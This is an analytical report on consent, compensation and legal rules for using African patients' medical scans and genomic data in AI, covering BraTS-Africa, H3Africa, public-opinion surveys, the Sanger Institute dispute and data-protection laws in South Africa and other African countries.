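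Adewole and colleagues reported in 2026 that the contest's six best methods of 2024 had Dice scores 9.4% higher than in 2023, and that the distance between the programs' boundaries and the radiologists' fell by 57%. DQBM interprets this as showing the value of regional data, but the evidence is weak because teams had African scans in both years, and the methods and competitors changed. None of the results above comes from a direct test of the effect of regional data, in which a team would train one program on foreign scans alone and an identical one on the same scans plus the Nigerian cases, then test both on hidden Nigerian scans.

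The benefit for testing is much clearer. Kaşkaya and Şen could find the nine failures because they had labelled African scans to test on. A hospital relying on the Spanish results would have had no warning of them.

### Consent for stored scans

The 2023 plan describes the scans as collected retrospectively from ordinary care. It doesn't state whether patients consented or a research ethics committee waived consent. A waiver seems more likely, but this is an inference from the fact that researchers often rely on one for old scans, as in the South Korean study *Impact of MRI sequence heterogeneity on deep learning–based segmentation of brain metastases*.

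Glioma makes the argument for a waiver unusually strong. About 80% of patients die within two years of diagnosis, according to Adewole and colleagues. If a hospital wanted to share scans taken three years ago and asked only surviving patients for consent, it could share fewer than one scan in five, and those would come disproportionately from people with slower-growing tumours. A model trained on them would have too few examples of the aggressive disease that most patients have. Asking bereaved relatives would reduce this bias, but it takes staff time and can cause distress. The privacy risk is also lower than with a skin photograph, because the face and the patient's details have been removed.

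The argument against a waiver concerns how the scans are used afterwards. Developers can download the African scans from The Cancer Imaging Archive, an American repository. The licence lets anyone use them, even commercially, as long as they credit the source, whereas AfriMed-QA and PASSION restrict commercial use. An ethics committee weighing the risks of one study cannot assess uses that nobody has yet proposed. A waiver followed by open release therefore gives developers at least as much freedom as broad consent would, although the patients have agreed to nothing. A patient who would have accepted university research but refused a company has no chance to say so before release, and objecting afterwards is too late, as with SCIN.

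Hospitals can combine patient consent with a waiver of consent. *A Multi-Center, Multi-Parametric MRI Dataset of Primary and Secondary Brain Tumors*, a study from China, asked living patients for consent at their follow-up visits and used a waiver only for those who had died. *Self-Supervised Text-Vision Alignment for Automated Brain MRI Abnormality Detection*, a British study, had a waiver for stored scans but still left out patients whose records lacked consent to future research.

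A waiver is easiest to defend for patients who have died or whom the hospital cannot trace. It is much harder to defend for people scanned since BraTS-Africa began in 2023, because participating centres knew by then that they might share scans, and staff could have asked for permission at the appointment.

### Nigerian scans with signed consent

Another group in Nigeria got signed consent from participants or their guardians for both diagnosis and research. Its paper, *A labeled Clinical-MRI dataset of Nigerian brains* (Wogu, Filima and colleagues, 2023), describes scans of 88 people from two imaging centres in Port Harcourt and one in Abuja. Thirty-two had dementia, 20 had Parkinson's disease and 36 were healthy. To get the scans, developers must identify themselves, explain their purpose to a committee and sign a legally binding agreement. According to the paper, anyone who accepts the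 terms can have the data, so it is unclear how selective the committee is.

The dataset has stronger consent than BraTS-Africa, but it is a poor basis for a dementia test. The people with dementia were 65 years old on average, and the healthy people were 33. Brains shrink with age, so a model could separate the groups without learning anything about dementia. Mouheb and colleagues warn of this problem in their results. Their best model scored 0.86 on 50 of the Nigerian scans, and the best model on American scans scored 0.84. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random person with dementia above a random healthy person, so guessing would give 0.5.

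The choice of centres creates a second shortcut. All the healthy participants came from southern Nigeria, while 13 of the 32 people with dementia came from the region that includes Abuja. A model that learned to recognise the Abuja scanner could correctly label its scans as dementia from that alone. Scanning healthy people of similar ages at every centre would deal with both problems, but it would cost more than collecting scans doctors had already ordered.

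### Prizes for the best datasets

Doctors from Nigerian hospitals helped write the BraTS-Africa papers, but the prize money goes to teams that write software. *Themed Challenges to Solve Data Scarcity in Africa* (Yakubu et al., 2025) proposes giving prizes for the data instead. Udunna Anazodo and Maruf Adewole co-wrote both this paper and the BraTS-Africa plan. Each contest would focus on one or more brain diseases, and African clinicians would compete to submit the best-prepared set of scans. A prize might go to the dataset with the fullest demographic details or the most carefully checked labels. Yakubu and colleagues expect the prizes to attract clinicians, along with co-authorship of studies, training in data curation and AI, and greater visibility among their colleagues.

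To enter, clinicians would have to meet set standards for completeness and accuracy, publish their labelling method and make the data accessible to others. They would also have to remove identifying details and show that an ethics board or similar body had checked that there was appropriate consent for sharing. Read strictly, that last condition would exclude archives shared under a waiver of consent. Clinicians would also need evidence of compliance with privacy laws, but the two laws named in the proposal are European and American, and an African hospital has to follow its own country's law first. Clinicians could submit scans without labels, which would help hospitals that have no specialist to spare.

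Yakubu and colleagues give no date or prize fund for a competition to pool hospital brain scans, and it is unclear whether anyone has held one. The closest example is the Deep Learning Indaba's 2025 call for African datasets.

The proposal's biggest weakness is that prizes go only to the winners, and only after the work is done. Suppose ten hospitals each spend $10,000 preparing scans for an equal chance at a single $20,000 prize. Each hospital would get back $2,000 on average. The organisers would get $100,000 worth of work for $20,000, and nine hospitals would lose everything they spent. Co-authorship might make up for this at a university hospital, where publications help careers. It is worth less to private clinics, which Yakubu and colleagues say operate nearly all of Africa's imaging facilities.

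The conditions also favour hospitals that already have digital archives, specialists and an ethics committee, so a contest judged on quality would tend to reward the hospitals that need help least. Yakubu and colleagues want judges to consider diversity as well, but a rural clinic with one scanner can't assemble a diverse dataset alone. Organisers could let clinics enter jointly and pay every accepted entrant a small sum in advance. They could also reserve a prize for first-time contributors, as BraTS-Africa planned to do for African teams.

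Patients would receive none of the prize money. Yakubu and colleagues expect them to gain from better diagnosis and more personalised treatment, but that depends on what care they can get. According to Adewole and colleagues' 2023 plan, glioma death rates fell by 10–30% in the Global North between 1990 and 2016 but rose by about 25% in sub-Saharan Africa. They list late diagnosis and shortages of treatment and specialists among the likely reasons. A more accurate tumour outline is of little use to a patient who can't have surgery or radiotherapy. Contest rules could at least require developers to give any resulting software free to the hospitals that supplied the scans.

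### Grants, training and graded datasets

Grants pay in advance, so a hospital can hire someone before the work begins, and the funder bears the risk that the data turn out to be poor. The Lacuna Fund, which finances datasets for machine learning in poorer countries, supported the collection of the BraTS-Africa scans. After a grant ends, though, the dataset still needs storage and corrections.

Training is more of an incentive for individuals than for institutions. The SPARK Academy teaches deep learning for medical imaging and is part of CAMERA, a consortium for MRI education in Africa that also supported BraTS-Africa. Ankomah and colleagues credit the academy's 2025 summer school with preparing them for their winning entry, and five of the team's eight members were based at Ghanaian universities. Their win is encouraging evidence that Africans can build leading software from African scans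 if they have the training. They also needed computing power, some of which came from a Canadian research network and the University of Washington. The hospitals that supplied the scans don't necessarily benefit, since SPARK's graduates can work anywhere.

Singh's 2026 proposal would link funding to the measured quality of datasets. It builds on Medical Imaging Datasets for India (MIDAS), a programme run by the Indian Council of Medical Research and two partners in Bangalore. MIDAS scores each dataset from 0 to 100, based on how well it represents patients and on its documentation, technical quality and governance. The score determines a grade from bronze to diamond, and outside auditors check the dataset before release. The first dataset to reach gold, in October 2024, contained 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six Indian cancer centres. Developers downloaded it 738 times in its first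 month on India's national AI platform.

Grades have an advantage over prizes because every hospital that meets the standard can earn a grade, whoever else applies. Grading would also expose weaknesses that don't count in a prize for software. BraTS-Africa would probably lose marks for documentation, because the public dataset gives no ages or sexes, nobody confirmed the diagnoses from tissue samples, and Kaşkaya and Şen found that its sources give different numbers of centres.

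The money is less certain to reach the hospitals. Singh's proposal is modelled on an English scheme that releases the last part of an award only if a developer's software meets accuracy and fairness targets on a national set of chest scans. Singh expects developers to invest in better datasets to earn such payments. But unless the contract gave the hospitals a share, developers could keep the payment and leave the hospitals to cover the cost of the data. For upkeep, Singh suggests combining World Bank loans, charitable grants and a small levy on AI-assisted tests. Where patients pay for their own tests, the levy could be added to their bills. Singh acknowledges that nobody has yet published figures for the financial return on maintaining such datasets.

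### AFRICAI and AfNiA

Two projects aim to store African scans permanently. AFRICAI is a planned repository of public medical images, mainly from African populations. When Yakubu and colleagues wrote their proposal, AFRICAI was due to launch at MICCAI 2024, a major conference on medical image computing. They don't report that it held any scans, and it's unclear how many it has now.

The Africa Neuroimaging Archive (AfNiA) pools brain MRI scans and clinical details from clinics in several countries, and it too has received money from the Lacuna Fund. Its managers were still working out the access rules in January 2026, according to Anazodo, Adewole and Dako (2026), in *Africa Neuroimaging Archive (AfNiA)*. By then, developers could download the BraTS-Africa scans from the American archive.

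Yakubu and colleagues suggest that clinicians could later move to federated learning, which might let hospitals keep their scans. The model trains at each hospital, in turn or in parallel, and only its updated settings are shared. This would remove the need for open release, and with it the strongest objection to a waiver. But each hospital would need a reliable connection and a computer powerful enough to train the model, and Yakubu and colleagues list both among the things African hospitals lack.

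## What people in five African countries say about giving data for AI

Nobody can now ask most of the patients in BraTS-Africa whether they would have shared their scans, so the nearest substitute is to ask other people about comparable projects. In *Nteasee* ("to understand" in Twi, a Ghanaian language), Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues (2025) asked 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. They also interviewed 50 experts in health, policy and AI. Google funded the study, and all the researchers were current or former Google employees.

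A market-research company ran the public survey online, in English, during one week of November 2023. Respondents had to have finished secondary school, read complex English "very well" and know at least a little about AI. About 70% had a bachelor's degree or higher, and 79% were between 21 and 39. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the views of rural patients with less education.

About three-quarters of the respondents said they would probably trust a diagnosis made partly with AI. Two-thirds thought AI was likely to strengthen rich countries at Africa's expense, so many respondents held both views.

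### An American company or a local one?

Near the end of the survey, the researchers described a company that needed more data from people in the respondent's country to improve a health chatbot. A randomly chosen 335 respondents were told the company was HealthMax International, based in the United States, and the other 337 were told it was HealthMax Afrique, based in their own country. In both versions, the company promised to publish the data so that others could use them to improve health, but it would keep some ownership rights and might be allowed to sell the data or pass them to third parties such as health insurers. Respondents said how likely they were to take part, then rated the project from 1 to 5 on four possible benefits and four possible harms.

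Asiedu and colleagues report that people viewed the project favourably whether the company named was American or local. Their text gives no percentage for willingness to take part, so the comparison depends on the ratings. Positive ratings were about 5% higher on average for the local company. The clearest difference was in privacy, which 56% of people rated a high or very high concern with the American company, compared with 46% for the local one. They found no significant difference in concern about exploitation or "data colonialism", the idea that foreign companies extract data from poorer countries as colonial powers extracted raw materials.

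The ten-point privacy gap is probably real, but it is imprecise. Its 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 335 + 0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 337) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points

The true gap among people like these could therefore be anywhere from about 2.5 to 17.5 points. The observed gap was also the largest of the four on harms, and comparing more ratings makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance. Chance alone would produce a gap this large on a single rating in about 1% of surveys, and on at least one of the eight ratings in up to about 8%.

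The other results are weaker. A five-point difference on a single rating could be due to chance. The survey could also easily have missed a real difference of that size, so the lack of a significant difference on exploitation doesn't show that the company's nationality is irrelevant.

HealthMax Afrique offered no better protection than its American counterpart, since either company might sell the data to an insurer. Yet the local name seems to have reassured some people about this risk. They may have had a good reason, because a Nigerian can more easily complain about or sue a company in Lagos than one in California. But developers shouldn't treat local ownership as a privacy safeguard, and nearly half the respondents had serious privacy concerns even about the local company.

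The scenario also left out much of what a consent form has to cover, including payment, withdrawal and the removal of names. The experiment measured how much people trust a company, but it can't show which form of consent or compensation they want.

### What the experts recommended

The experts answered a question about how a researcher should collect pictures of skin disease in sub-Saharan Africa, both from hospitals and from people who send in their own photographs. This scenario closely resembles the PASSION project. The experts recommended informed consent, ethics approval, secure storage and appropriate compensation. They also wanted researchers to work with local colleagues, explain to communities what the data were for, collect from many regions and make sure that the people who supplied data benefited.

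Their list of bad practices included token roles for local researchers, withholding information, coercion, underpaying the people who label data, failing to make a model available where its data came from, and relying too much on community health workers. They also named crowdsourcing, hospital records and online collection as sources of bias. These last warnings make more sense as advice to combine sources than to avoid them, since avoiding them all would rule out almost every method that African projects have used. That reading fits PASSION's finding that a model trained on data from three centres did better than models trained on data from two.

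In interviews, many experts were more suspicious than the public. A Kenyan doctor feared that foreigners might "use our information for research and to do funny things". Asiedu and colleagues conclude that the public doesn't simply share the experts' views on data colonialism, but the evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The interviewers asked the experts a series of questions about colonial history, including its dangers for AI. The public got far fewer such questions, yet 45% still saw some connection between AI and colonialism. People who join online survey panels may also be less worried than most about sharing information.

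Google, an American company that builds health AI, has an interest in the answer. The researchers describe the survey as blinded, which presumably means respondents didn't know who was behind it. The privacy result is also unwelcome for a company like Google, which makes the study harder to dismiss as self-serving.

### Broad consent or being asked again

Most studies of consent preferences concern stored blood and the health records attached to it. For *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model*, Ogunrin (2026) interviewed 30 medical researchers and four community elders in a Yoruba community in south-west Nigeria, and held focus groups with 50 other residents. Most adults over 30 accepted either broad consent or "blanket" consent, which allows any future use without restrictions or further ethics review. Residents aged 18 to 30 wanted researchers to ask them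 again before each new study.

The elders expected residents to want tiered consent or repeated requests for consent, but they were wrong about the older adults. They expected this partly because people might fear that their blood would be used in rituals, and they thought the local ruler's approval would help to overcome such fears. Most of the elders, researchers and younger residents still said that his approval could not replace an individual's own consent, but only a minority of the older adults agreed.

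The age difference is based on small numbers that are not entirely clear. Ogunrin gives the majority among adults as 16 of 20, although 27 of the 50 residents were adults. The reference number of one ethics approval suggests the project began around 2015. If so, most of the "youths" are now over 30, and it would be worth finding out whether they still want researchers to ask each time.

Ogunrin proposes letting each donor choose a form of consent and change it later. This would suit both age groups, but an archive would have to record every choice and keep in touch with everyone who wanted to be asked again.

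Most people tend to accept broad consent when a survey asks only whether it is acceptable. Ogunrin reports that 86.2% of 500 people surveyed in Uganda found it acceptable, citing *Health care users’ acceptance of broad consent for storage of biological materials* (Nansumba, Flaviano and colleagues, 2022). *It’s my blood*, a South African study from 2014, cites an earlier Ugandan survey in which 95% of 343 participants would let researchers reuse a sample without asking again if an ethics board approved. It also cites an Egyptian survey in which 44.3% of 600 participants wanted the consent form to have a separate section on storage and future use. These results are compatible, because a person can approve of reuse and still want to be asked about it separately. Ogunrin says it is unclear whether participants in such studies heard about the alternatives. If they didn't, the 86.2% figure doesn't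 show that Ugandans prefer broad consent to tiered consent.

These studies rarely include people who refuse to take part in research. *Use of broad consent and related procedures in genomics research*, a 2019 study from Zambia, included interviews with three people who had declined to join a genetic study of rheumatic heart disease, along with 18 participants and five staff. Interviewees generally found broad consent reasonable if researchers explained why they were storing the samples, but some wanted any reuse to relate to the original disease. A hospital that accepted this limit could not use its heart patients' records to train an unrelated AI product.

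### Patients who did not know about reuse

Patients need to know that their records may be reused before they can prefer one form of consent to another. For *Preferences for onward health data use in the electronic age* (2023), LeFevre, Welte and colleagues interviewed 62 pregnant women and new mothers and 12 health workers at three public clinics in South Africa in late 2021. Most of the women did not know that their records were used for anything beyond their own care. None had heard of the Western Cape's provincial data centre, which combines laboratory and pharmacy records for research.

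When interviewers explained the idea, most women were willing to let health researchers use their records without their names. Some refused, and others doubted that the records would be anonymous. Many misunderstood the question, so a refusal does not necessarily mean that a woman objected to research. These women thought of their records as a paper folder and worried that if someone removed their name from it, the staff would no longer know who they were or how to treat them.

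Better wording can remove only some of this confusion. *Translating the consent form is the tip of the iceberg* (2024) describes how a consent script for the same kinds of reuse was tested in five South African languages through 54 interviews and revised after each round. Some phrases were hard to translate, but misunderstandings also came from differences in people's background knowledge and from unequal power between patients and staff.

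The health workers interviewed by LeFevre and colleagues thought patients might feel unable to refuse the person treating them, so they wanted someone else to ask for consent. Patients preferred to fill in the form themselves. The health workers' concern seems justified, because clerks at some Western Cape sites told women who didn't provide an address and phone numbers that they would be seen after those who did. Patients at a clinic like that may sign a data form only because they want to see a nurse.

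These women were asked about research by the Department of Health, which they often confused with their own clinic, so we can't assume they would be as willing to give data to an AI company. *Electronic medical records in low-resource settings*, a 2026 review, reports that health stakeholders in Kenya worried specifically about private organisations obtaining and linking patient data without clear rules.

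### Payment and storage

There is less evidence on compensation. Silber (2025) studied whether people in sub-Saharan Africa who were reached online would take part in health research in person, and stressed that adequate payment and trust in the sponsor matter. Willingness was consistently linked to trust in science, but to almost no social or demographic characteristics.

*The Impact of Research Results Feedback on the Lived Experiences* (2025) reports the views of older South Africans who took part in AWI-Gen, a genetic study. Some appreciated the food, transport money and payment they received, but wished the payment were larger. Some used the payment to support their families, especially in households without a government grant. A higher payment could be fairer to these participants, but it would raise the risk of undue inducement. In one Kenyan case, payment made people's consent legally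 invalid.

Researchers can find out how much people value privacy by making them choose between it and other things they want. In *Designing Artificial Intelligence-Powered Health Care Assistants to Reach Vulnerable Populations*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2025) showed 300 South African students pairs of imaginary AI health assistants and had them pick one from each pair. The assistants differed in eight features, including language, cost and data storage.

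The students were less likely to choose an assistant that stored their questions and answers permanently than one that deleted them immediately (odds ratio 0.80). If two assistants were otherwise identical, about 44% of choices would go to the one that kept the data. Having to pay for mobile data had almost the same effect (odds ratio 0.81). By contrast, about 63% of choices would go to an assistant with a password-protected account over one that asked for no personal details, so many students were evidently willing to give an email address or phone number in return for security.

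The students could not reject both assistants, so the experiment doesn't show how many would refuse to share data at all. The researchers also asked only about data stored for the assistant's own use, not about training other models. But the same method would suit hospital records. Researchers could vary the payment, the type of consent and whether a university or a company would use the data, then calculate how much extra payment would make up for a use that patients disliked.

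### Stated and actual agreement

None of these studies compared people's answers about a hypothetical offer with what the same people did when they later received that offer. The closest available comparison is between survey answers and other people's responses to real requests.

| Request | People asked | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical: broad consent for samples and data | 500 healthcare users in Uganda | 86.2% found it acceptable |
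| Hypothetical: reuse of a sample with ethics approval | 343 research participants in Uganda | 95% would agree |
| Real: Penda's general form, including research use of data | Patients at clinics in Nairobi | Accepted in 77.7% of eligible visits |
| Real: written consent to Penda's later AI trial | 10,913 eligible patients in Nairobi | 3% declined |
| Real: Google's advertisements for skin photographs | About 657,000 people in the United States | One in 114 sent photographs |

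The Ugandan figures are higher than the acceptance rate for Penda's general form, as one would expect if people are more generous in surveys than in practice, but the countries and requests differ too much to measure the effect. The two Penda results are easier to compare because they come from the same company's clinics, only months apart. Patients seldom refused when a research assistant explained one trial in person, but accepted the general form less often. A clear explanation may have persuaded them, or they may have found it harder to refuse someone face to face. Google's advertisements got by far the lowest response, probably because taking part required some effort and nobody asked in person.

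At the end of the Nteasee survey, Asiedu and colleagues also invited respondents to contribute data by writing three to five fictional health questions for a chatbot. They told respondents that the answers would be public and might help improve AI tools for Africa. The team analysed 520 questions, so if each contributor wrote three, only about 173 of the 672 respondents, or one in four, took part. An invented question reveals little about anyone's health, so some of the others were surely just tired after half an hour of questions.

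## Broad consent in African genomics and South African law

Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa) is a research programme that studies how genes and environment affect disease in African populations. It relies on broad consent, and has had to write consent forms, store participants' samples and data, and decide who may use them later, across 30 countries. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, and the US National Institutes of Health launched the programme in 2011 with the African Society of Human Genetics, and research began in 2012.

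### How H3Africa asked for consent

H3Africa grew to include 51 studies, and its funders required them to obtain broad consent for data sharing (Schultz, Agamah and colleagues, *Webinar report*, 2023). The programme's guidelines defined broad consent as permission for future research that has ethics approval, with the option to withdraw. *Addressing ethical issues in H3Africa research* reports that ethics committee members at a workshop did not share that definition and also spoke of "open" and "blanket" consent. The difference matters because blanket consent, as Ogunrin used the term in Nigeria, involves no further ethics review.

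The programme consulted ethics committees early. *Engaging research ethics committees to develop an ethics and governance framework* reports that 60 members of 40 committees in 18 countries met in Cape Town in June 2014 to discuss their concerns about broad consent and sample sharing. Studies also needed the support of the communities they recruited from. According to *Genomic and environmental risk factors for cardiometabolic diseases in Africa*, AWI-Gen, the genetic study whose older South African participants wished the payment were larger, adapted its community engagement and consent procedures to each country and to rural and urban settings.

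Projects did not have to follow the guidelines, and their consent forms varied. *Obtaining informed consent for genomics research in Africa* (Munung, Marshall and colleagues, 2015) examined documents from 13 projects that were recruiting in 22 countries. Seven used broad consent, five used tiered consent, and one, which collected only parasite samples, used specific consent. Some tiered forms asked whether researchers should destroy the sample afterwards or put it in a biobank, a store of samples and health information for later research. Others also let people limit reuse to related diseases. One group started with tiered consent but switched to broad consent for practical reasons.

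The forms also differed on who would judge later requests. Some named the original ethics committee, others a special committee or the biobank, and one the funder. Eight of the 13 projects didn't tell participants how long their samples would be kept, and only two mentioned that private-sector researchers might use them. People who gave blood to the same programme could therefore have agreed to quite different terms.

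### Who gets the samples and data

H3Africa researchers deposit samples in a central store and list them, with the linked data, in an online catalogue. Outside researchers apply to the Data and Biospecimen Access Committee. Its nine members include specialists in African ethics and law, according to *Accessing Biospecimens from the H3Africa Consortium*. *Novel functional insights into ischemic stroke biology* explains that, for the programme's stroke data, a committee checks that the request matches what participants agreed to, and the applicant signs a data use agreement.

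African researchers get time to analyse their own data before outsiders can. *Consent Codes* explains that they may have fewer resources than researchers in richer countries, who could otherwise publish first. *The African Female Breast Cancer Epidemiology Study Protocol* set the delay at one year after the end of the project. This incentive costs the funder nothing and, unlike a contest prize, rewards every team that collects data, but it doesn't benefit the participants.

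These archives hold more than DNA. SIREN is an H3Africa stroke project with its hub in Ibadan, Nigeria. *Biobanking in a Challenging African Environment* reports that by November 2017 the project had recruited 8,450 people and held 92,950 portions of blood, DNA from 6,150 people and 3,015 brain images. An AI developer with no interest in genetics could still use such images. Schultz and colleagues report that companies as well as universities have asked for H3Africa data.

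### What participants understood

*Informed consent in genomic research and biobanking* reports interviews with people six months after they had joined an H3Africa study. Most could describe in detail the tests, the blood and urine samples, and what staff had told them about the project. However, people can remember a blood test clearly without knowing who may use the blood later.

In the Ugandan survey by Nansumba and colleagues, 86.2% of people accepted broad consent, but almost half the respondents believed laboratories destroyed their samples immediately after testing, which gave them no reason to wonder about reuse. Most respondents understood the main points of a draft consent form, but the researchers questioned them right after discussing it, so they probably understood it better than they would have a month later.

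Poor literacy may be less of an obstacle to informed consent than researchers assume. In *A qualitative study on aspects of consent for genomic research*, participants in a sickle-cell study at Muhimbili National Hospital in Tanzania said their understanding depended mainly on how staff explained the research, in what language and for how long. Such explanations take staff time, which a hospital collecting thousands of scans for AI would have to budget for.

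Participants may also expect to hear what researchers found in their DNA. Only one of the 13 projects that Munung and colleagues examined would give people their genetic results on request. Some projects explained in their consent forms that the results could take a long time, or that researchers don't yet understand well how genes cause disease.

### The dispute over the Sanger Institute

A 2019 dispute over southern African DNA showed the trouble that can follow when someone proposes a product based on samples given for research. A former employee of the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genetics laboratory near Cambridge in England, alleged that it had tried to turn African partners' DNA data into a research tool for sale. The samples came from indigenous groups in countries including South Africa and Botswana. According to TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples*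 (2019), donors had been told that the samples were for research on "population history and human evolution". In March 2019 Stellenbosch University in South Africa demanded the return of the samples and data, but seven months later it had received neither.

The Sanger Institute denied the allegations. It said that someone working there had proposed a commercial project but the institute had not pursued it, and that the institute had earned nothing from the research. A barrister who investigated in 2018 found no wrongdoing. Intellectual-property lawyers later concluded that the institute had not breached any contract or infringed anyone's intellectual property.

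Malherbe and Harriman, in *When Research Collaboration and Equitable Partnerships Go Wrong*, give Stellenbosch's side (Malherbe works there). The university sent the samples to an American partner under a material transfer agreement, a contract that barred the partner from passing them on without Stellenbosch's written consent. The samples still went to a second American university and then to Sanger, both times without Stellenbosch's approval. Malherbe and Harriman blame the first American partner for failing to enforce the contract when a researcher left. They add that American law, unlike South African law, doesn't treat extracted DNA as human tissue. They also say that Sanger used the material commercially, which Sanger denies.

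Both accounts can be partly true. The contract that Malherbe and Harriman describe bound Stellenbosch's American partner, so Sanger may have broken no contract of its own even if the samples reached it improperly. A legal opinion on contracts and intellectual property doesn't settle whether the donors would have agreed to a product. The public evidence doesn't support the claim that Sanger sold anything made from the samples. The case still harmed trust. *Trust as moral currency*, a 2024 study of African health researchers, cites it as a recent example of exploitation in data sharing.

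According to Malherbe and Harriman, Sanger offered to discuss benefit-sharing only after the whistleblower had come forward. Stellenbosch refused because the donors had consented only to research. That refusal is hard to fault, since the university could not sell rights that the donors had not given it. It could have asked the donors for new consent, though some might have been impossible to find. It did ask the communities to support its effort to get the samples back.

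The controversy also reached H3Africa, which had designed its own genotyping array, a chip that tests DNA at many preselected points where people differ. Most arrays available in 2015 covered African variation poorly. According to H3Africa, the designers chose 350 samples partly by consent category, taking only those whose consent forms set no restriction or did not prohibit for-profit use. They also used combined data from Sanger. Illumina, an American company, made the array and could sell it at cost to researchers whose work would benefit Africans. The company received a list of DNA points to test but no individual's data.

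Even so, H3Africa's members argued for more than two years about sharing with companies, according to Schultz and colleagues. There were concerns that some of the data behind the array had come from partner institutions without proper legal agreements. A review of forms from 18 H3Africa projects then found that only four used the word "commercialisation". Under the older convention, companies could use the data if the form didn't mention them. At an H3Africa webinar in July 2020, most participants wanted future forms to ask about commercial use explicitly. For older samples, they wanted researchers to contact donors again where possible and otherwise leave each case to an ethics committee. The 128 people who attended were mainly researchers, committee members and funders' staff, so their views can't be taken as those of the donors.

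### Does South African law require a specific purpose?

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), passed in 2013, requires consent to be specific and informed. Lawyers and researchers disagree about what "specific" means for health research. Thaldar and Townsend (2021) place broad consent roughly midway between blanket consent and asking participants again for each new study. They point out that broad consent can still allow an unlimited number of studies within its defined range.

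On the strict reading, a participant has to know the actual purpose, so a form that permits "future health research" isn't specific enough. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of "specific" and prevents researchers from using vague forms to get around the law. But it would make a biobank nearly useless, because researchers can't tell participants the purpose of studies that nobody has thought of yet.

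On the more permissive reading, a defined area of research can be specific enough if participants know about the arrangement and an ethics committee reviews each new use. South Africa's health department already accepts broad consent on that condition, according to *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples*. *Broad consent for biobank research in South Africa* argues that the country's rules should permit broad consent, and proposes amendments to remove ambiguity and set rules for data access. The need for these amendments suggests that the present wording leaves room for the strict reading. The permissive reading seems better suited to research, but an ethics guideline can't override an Act of Parliament.

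Researchers can also reuse data without relying on consent. Edgcumbe and Thaldar, in *'Encore, encore!'*, point out that researchers often assume they must ask participants again, although POPIA offers several other lawful grounds. The Act allows further use of data for research if the data are used solely for that purpose. The argument over "specific" therefore matters less for a university with an old archive. This provision helps a company less, because training a product for sale is difficult to describe as solely research.

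The Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf) tried to settle such questions with a draft *POPIA Code of Conduct for Research*. The code was meant to give researchers and the Information Regulator, which enforces the Act, one consistent interpretation. It would have bound everyone who processed personal information for research, including those outside the academy. The regulator gave public notice of the proposal in April 2023 but later that year declined to accredit it. Most of its objections concerned scope and enforcement, and ASSAf (2023) took this to mean that the regulator had not challenged the code's substance.

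ASSAf then gave up on a formal code and in May 2025 endorsed a voluntary framework. Its advice is the closest thing South African research institutions have to a common position.

| Proposed use or request | ASSAf's advice |
|---|---|
| Future research under broad consent | Allowed, with safeguards such as ethics review of each new use |
| Reuse for research without new consent | Sometimes allowed, for example when contacting participants would take disproportionate effort |
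| Commercial use | Needs explicit consent at collection, or new consent later; exceptions need ethics and legal review |
| Open-access release | Needs explicit consent and proper removal of identifying details |
| Withdrawal | Allowed unless the data are irreversibly anonymised or already part of published findings |

The framework gives researchers a defence against accusations of carelessness, but not legal certainty. ASSAf's *FAQs POPIA Framework* (2025) strongly recommends it but acknowledges that it isn't binding. Offences under the Act can bring fines of up to 10 million rand or ten years in prison, so a cautious university lawyer may still insist on specific consent. The rules may also change, as the regulator issued draft regulations for healthcare data in 2025, according to LEX Africa's *Code Red to Code Regulated* (2026).

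POPIA does not apply to de-identified data, meaning data that nobody can link back to a person. Replacing "John Smith" with "Participant 001" does not de-identify the data if someone keeps the list that connects the two. ASSAf advises that researchers can rarely make genetic data truly anonymous, because relatives share DNA and methods of re-identification keep improving. The Act might therefore not apply to a developer's carefully anonymised chest X-rays, but it would almost certainly apply to genomes.

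### Rules in other African countries

A project that pools data from several countries has to satisfy each country's law. *Cross-border data sharing for research in Africa* (Staunton, Edgcumbe and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 countries as of September 2024, and *Data protection legislation in Africa and pathways for enhancing compliance* (Munung, Staunton and colleagues, 2024) compares data laws across the continent. The table lists some of the sharpest differences from the two studies. Its last column is an inference from the rules.

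| Country | Rule | Likely effect on an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Reusing data for research needs consent from the person or an heir, and research data may serve only research | A hospital would have to approach families of patients who had died, and a company could hardly use research data for a product |
| Senegal | The data protection authority must approve a protocol naming the aim, researchers, methods and period of use | Open-ended release to any developer would be hard to approve |
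| Zambia | Anyone except a public body needs official authorisation to use sensitive data for research, and must anonymise personal data | A company faces a step that a public hospital can skip |
| Tanzania | Tests must confirm that there is "no possibility" of re-identifying anonymous data | Genomes, and perhaps faces, would probably fail |
| Malawi | De-identified data seem to remain under the Act | Removing names would not end a developer's duties |

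Tunisia's rule about heirs would have made BraTS-Africa much harder to build, since most glioma patients die within two years. Malawi and South Africa treat de-identified data so differently that Malawian law could cover a set of X-rays that South African law does not.

Of the ten countries with data protection laws in Staunton and colleagues' comparison, all but Ghana set further conditions for sending data abroad. The most common grounds for a transfer are the person's consent and the adequacy of the receiving country's data protection. Staunton and colleagues judge consent unsuitable for moving large amounts of research data, and countries apply the adequacy test differently. An AI project that trains one model on data from five countries might therefore need five legal opinions before it starts.

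### Can ethics committees do the job?

Broad consent transfers much of the decision from the participant to a research ethics committee, so the participant's protection depends on what the committee members know. Cengiz, Kabanda and Moodley (2024) interviewed one committee member in each of 20 sub-Saharan countries between June 2022 and February 2023 for *Cross-border data sharing through the lens of research ethics committee members*. Most had reviewed research that relied on large amounts of data, but many thought they lacked the skills to judge it well. Interviewees wanted training, and some thought it should be compulsory before joining a committee.

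They described practical problems, such as researchers asking for data before writing a protocol and consent forms that left out sharing. One member recalled a student who had taken hospital specimens abroad for a doctorate without patients' consent. Another said that participants often don't know about later uses and that researchers can't trace them, adding, "I do not know how it can be solved". Several worked in countries without laws on data sharing, where foreign researchers could collect data and publish without crediting local colleagues.

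The interviewees disagreed about remedies. Some wanted a single national contract for data transfers, so that weaker institutions would not have to accept a partner's terms. Others thought each institution needed its own because no national contract could cover every case. Some wanted a separate access committee, like H3Africa's, to handle data requests, though a few interviewees didn't know what such a committee was.

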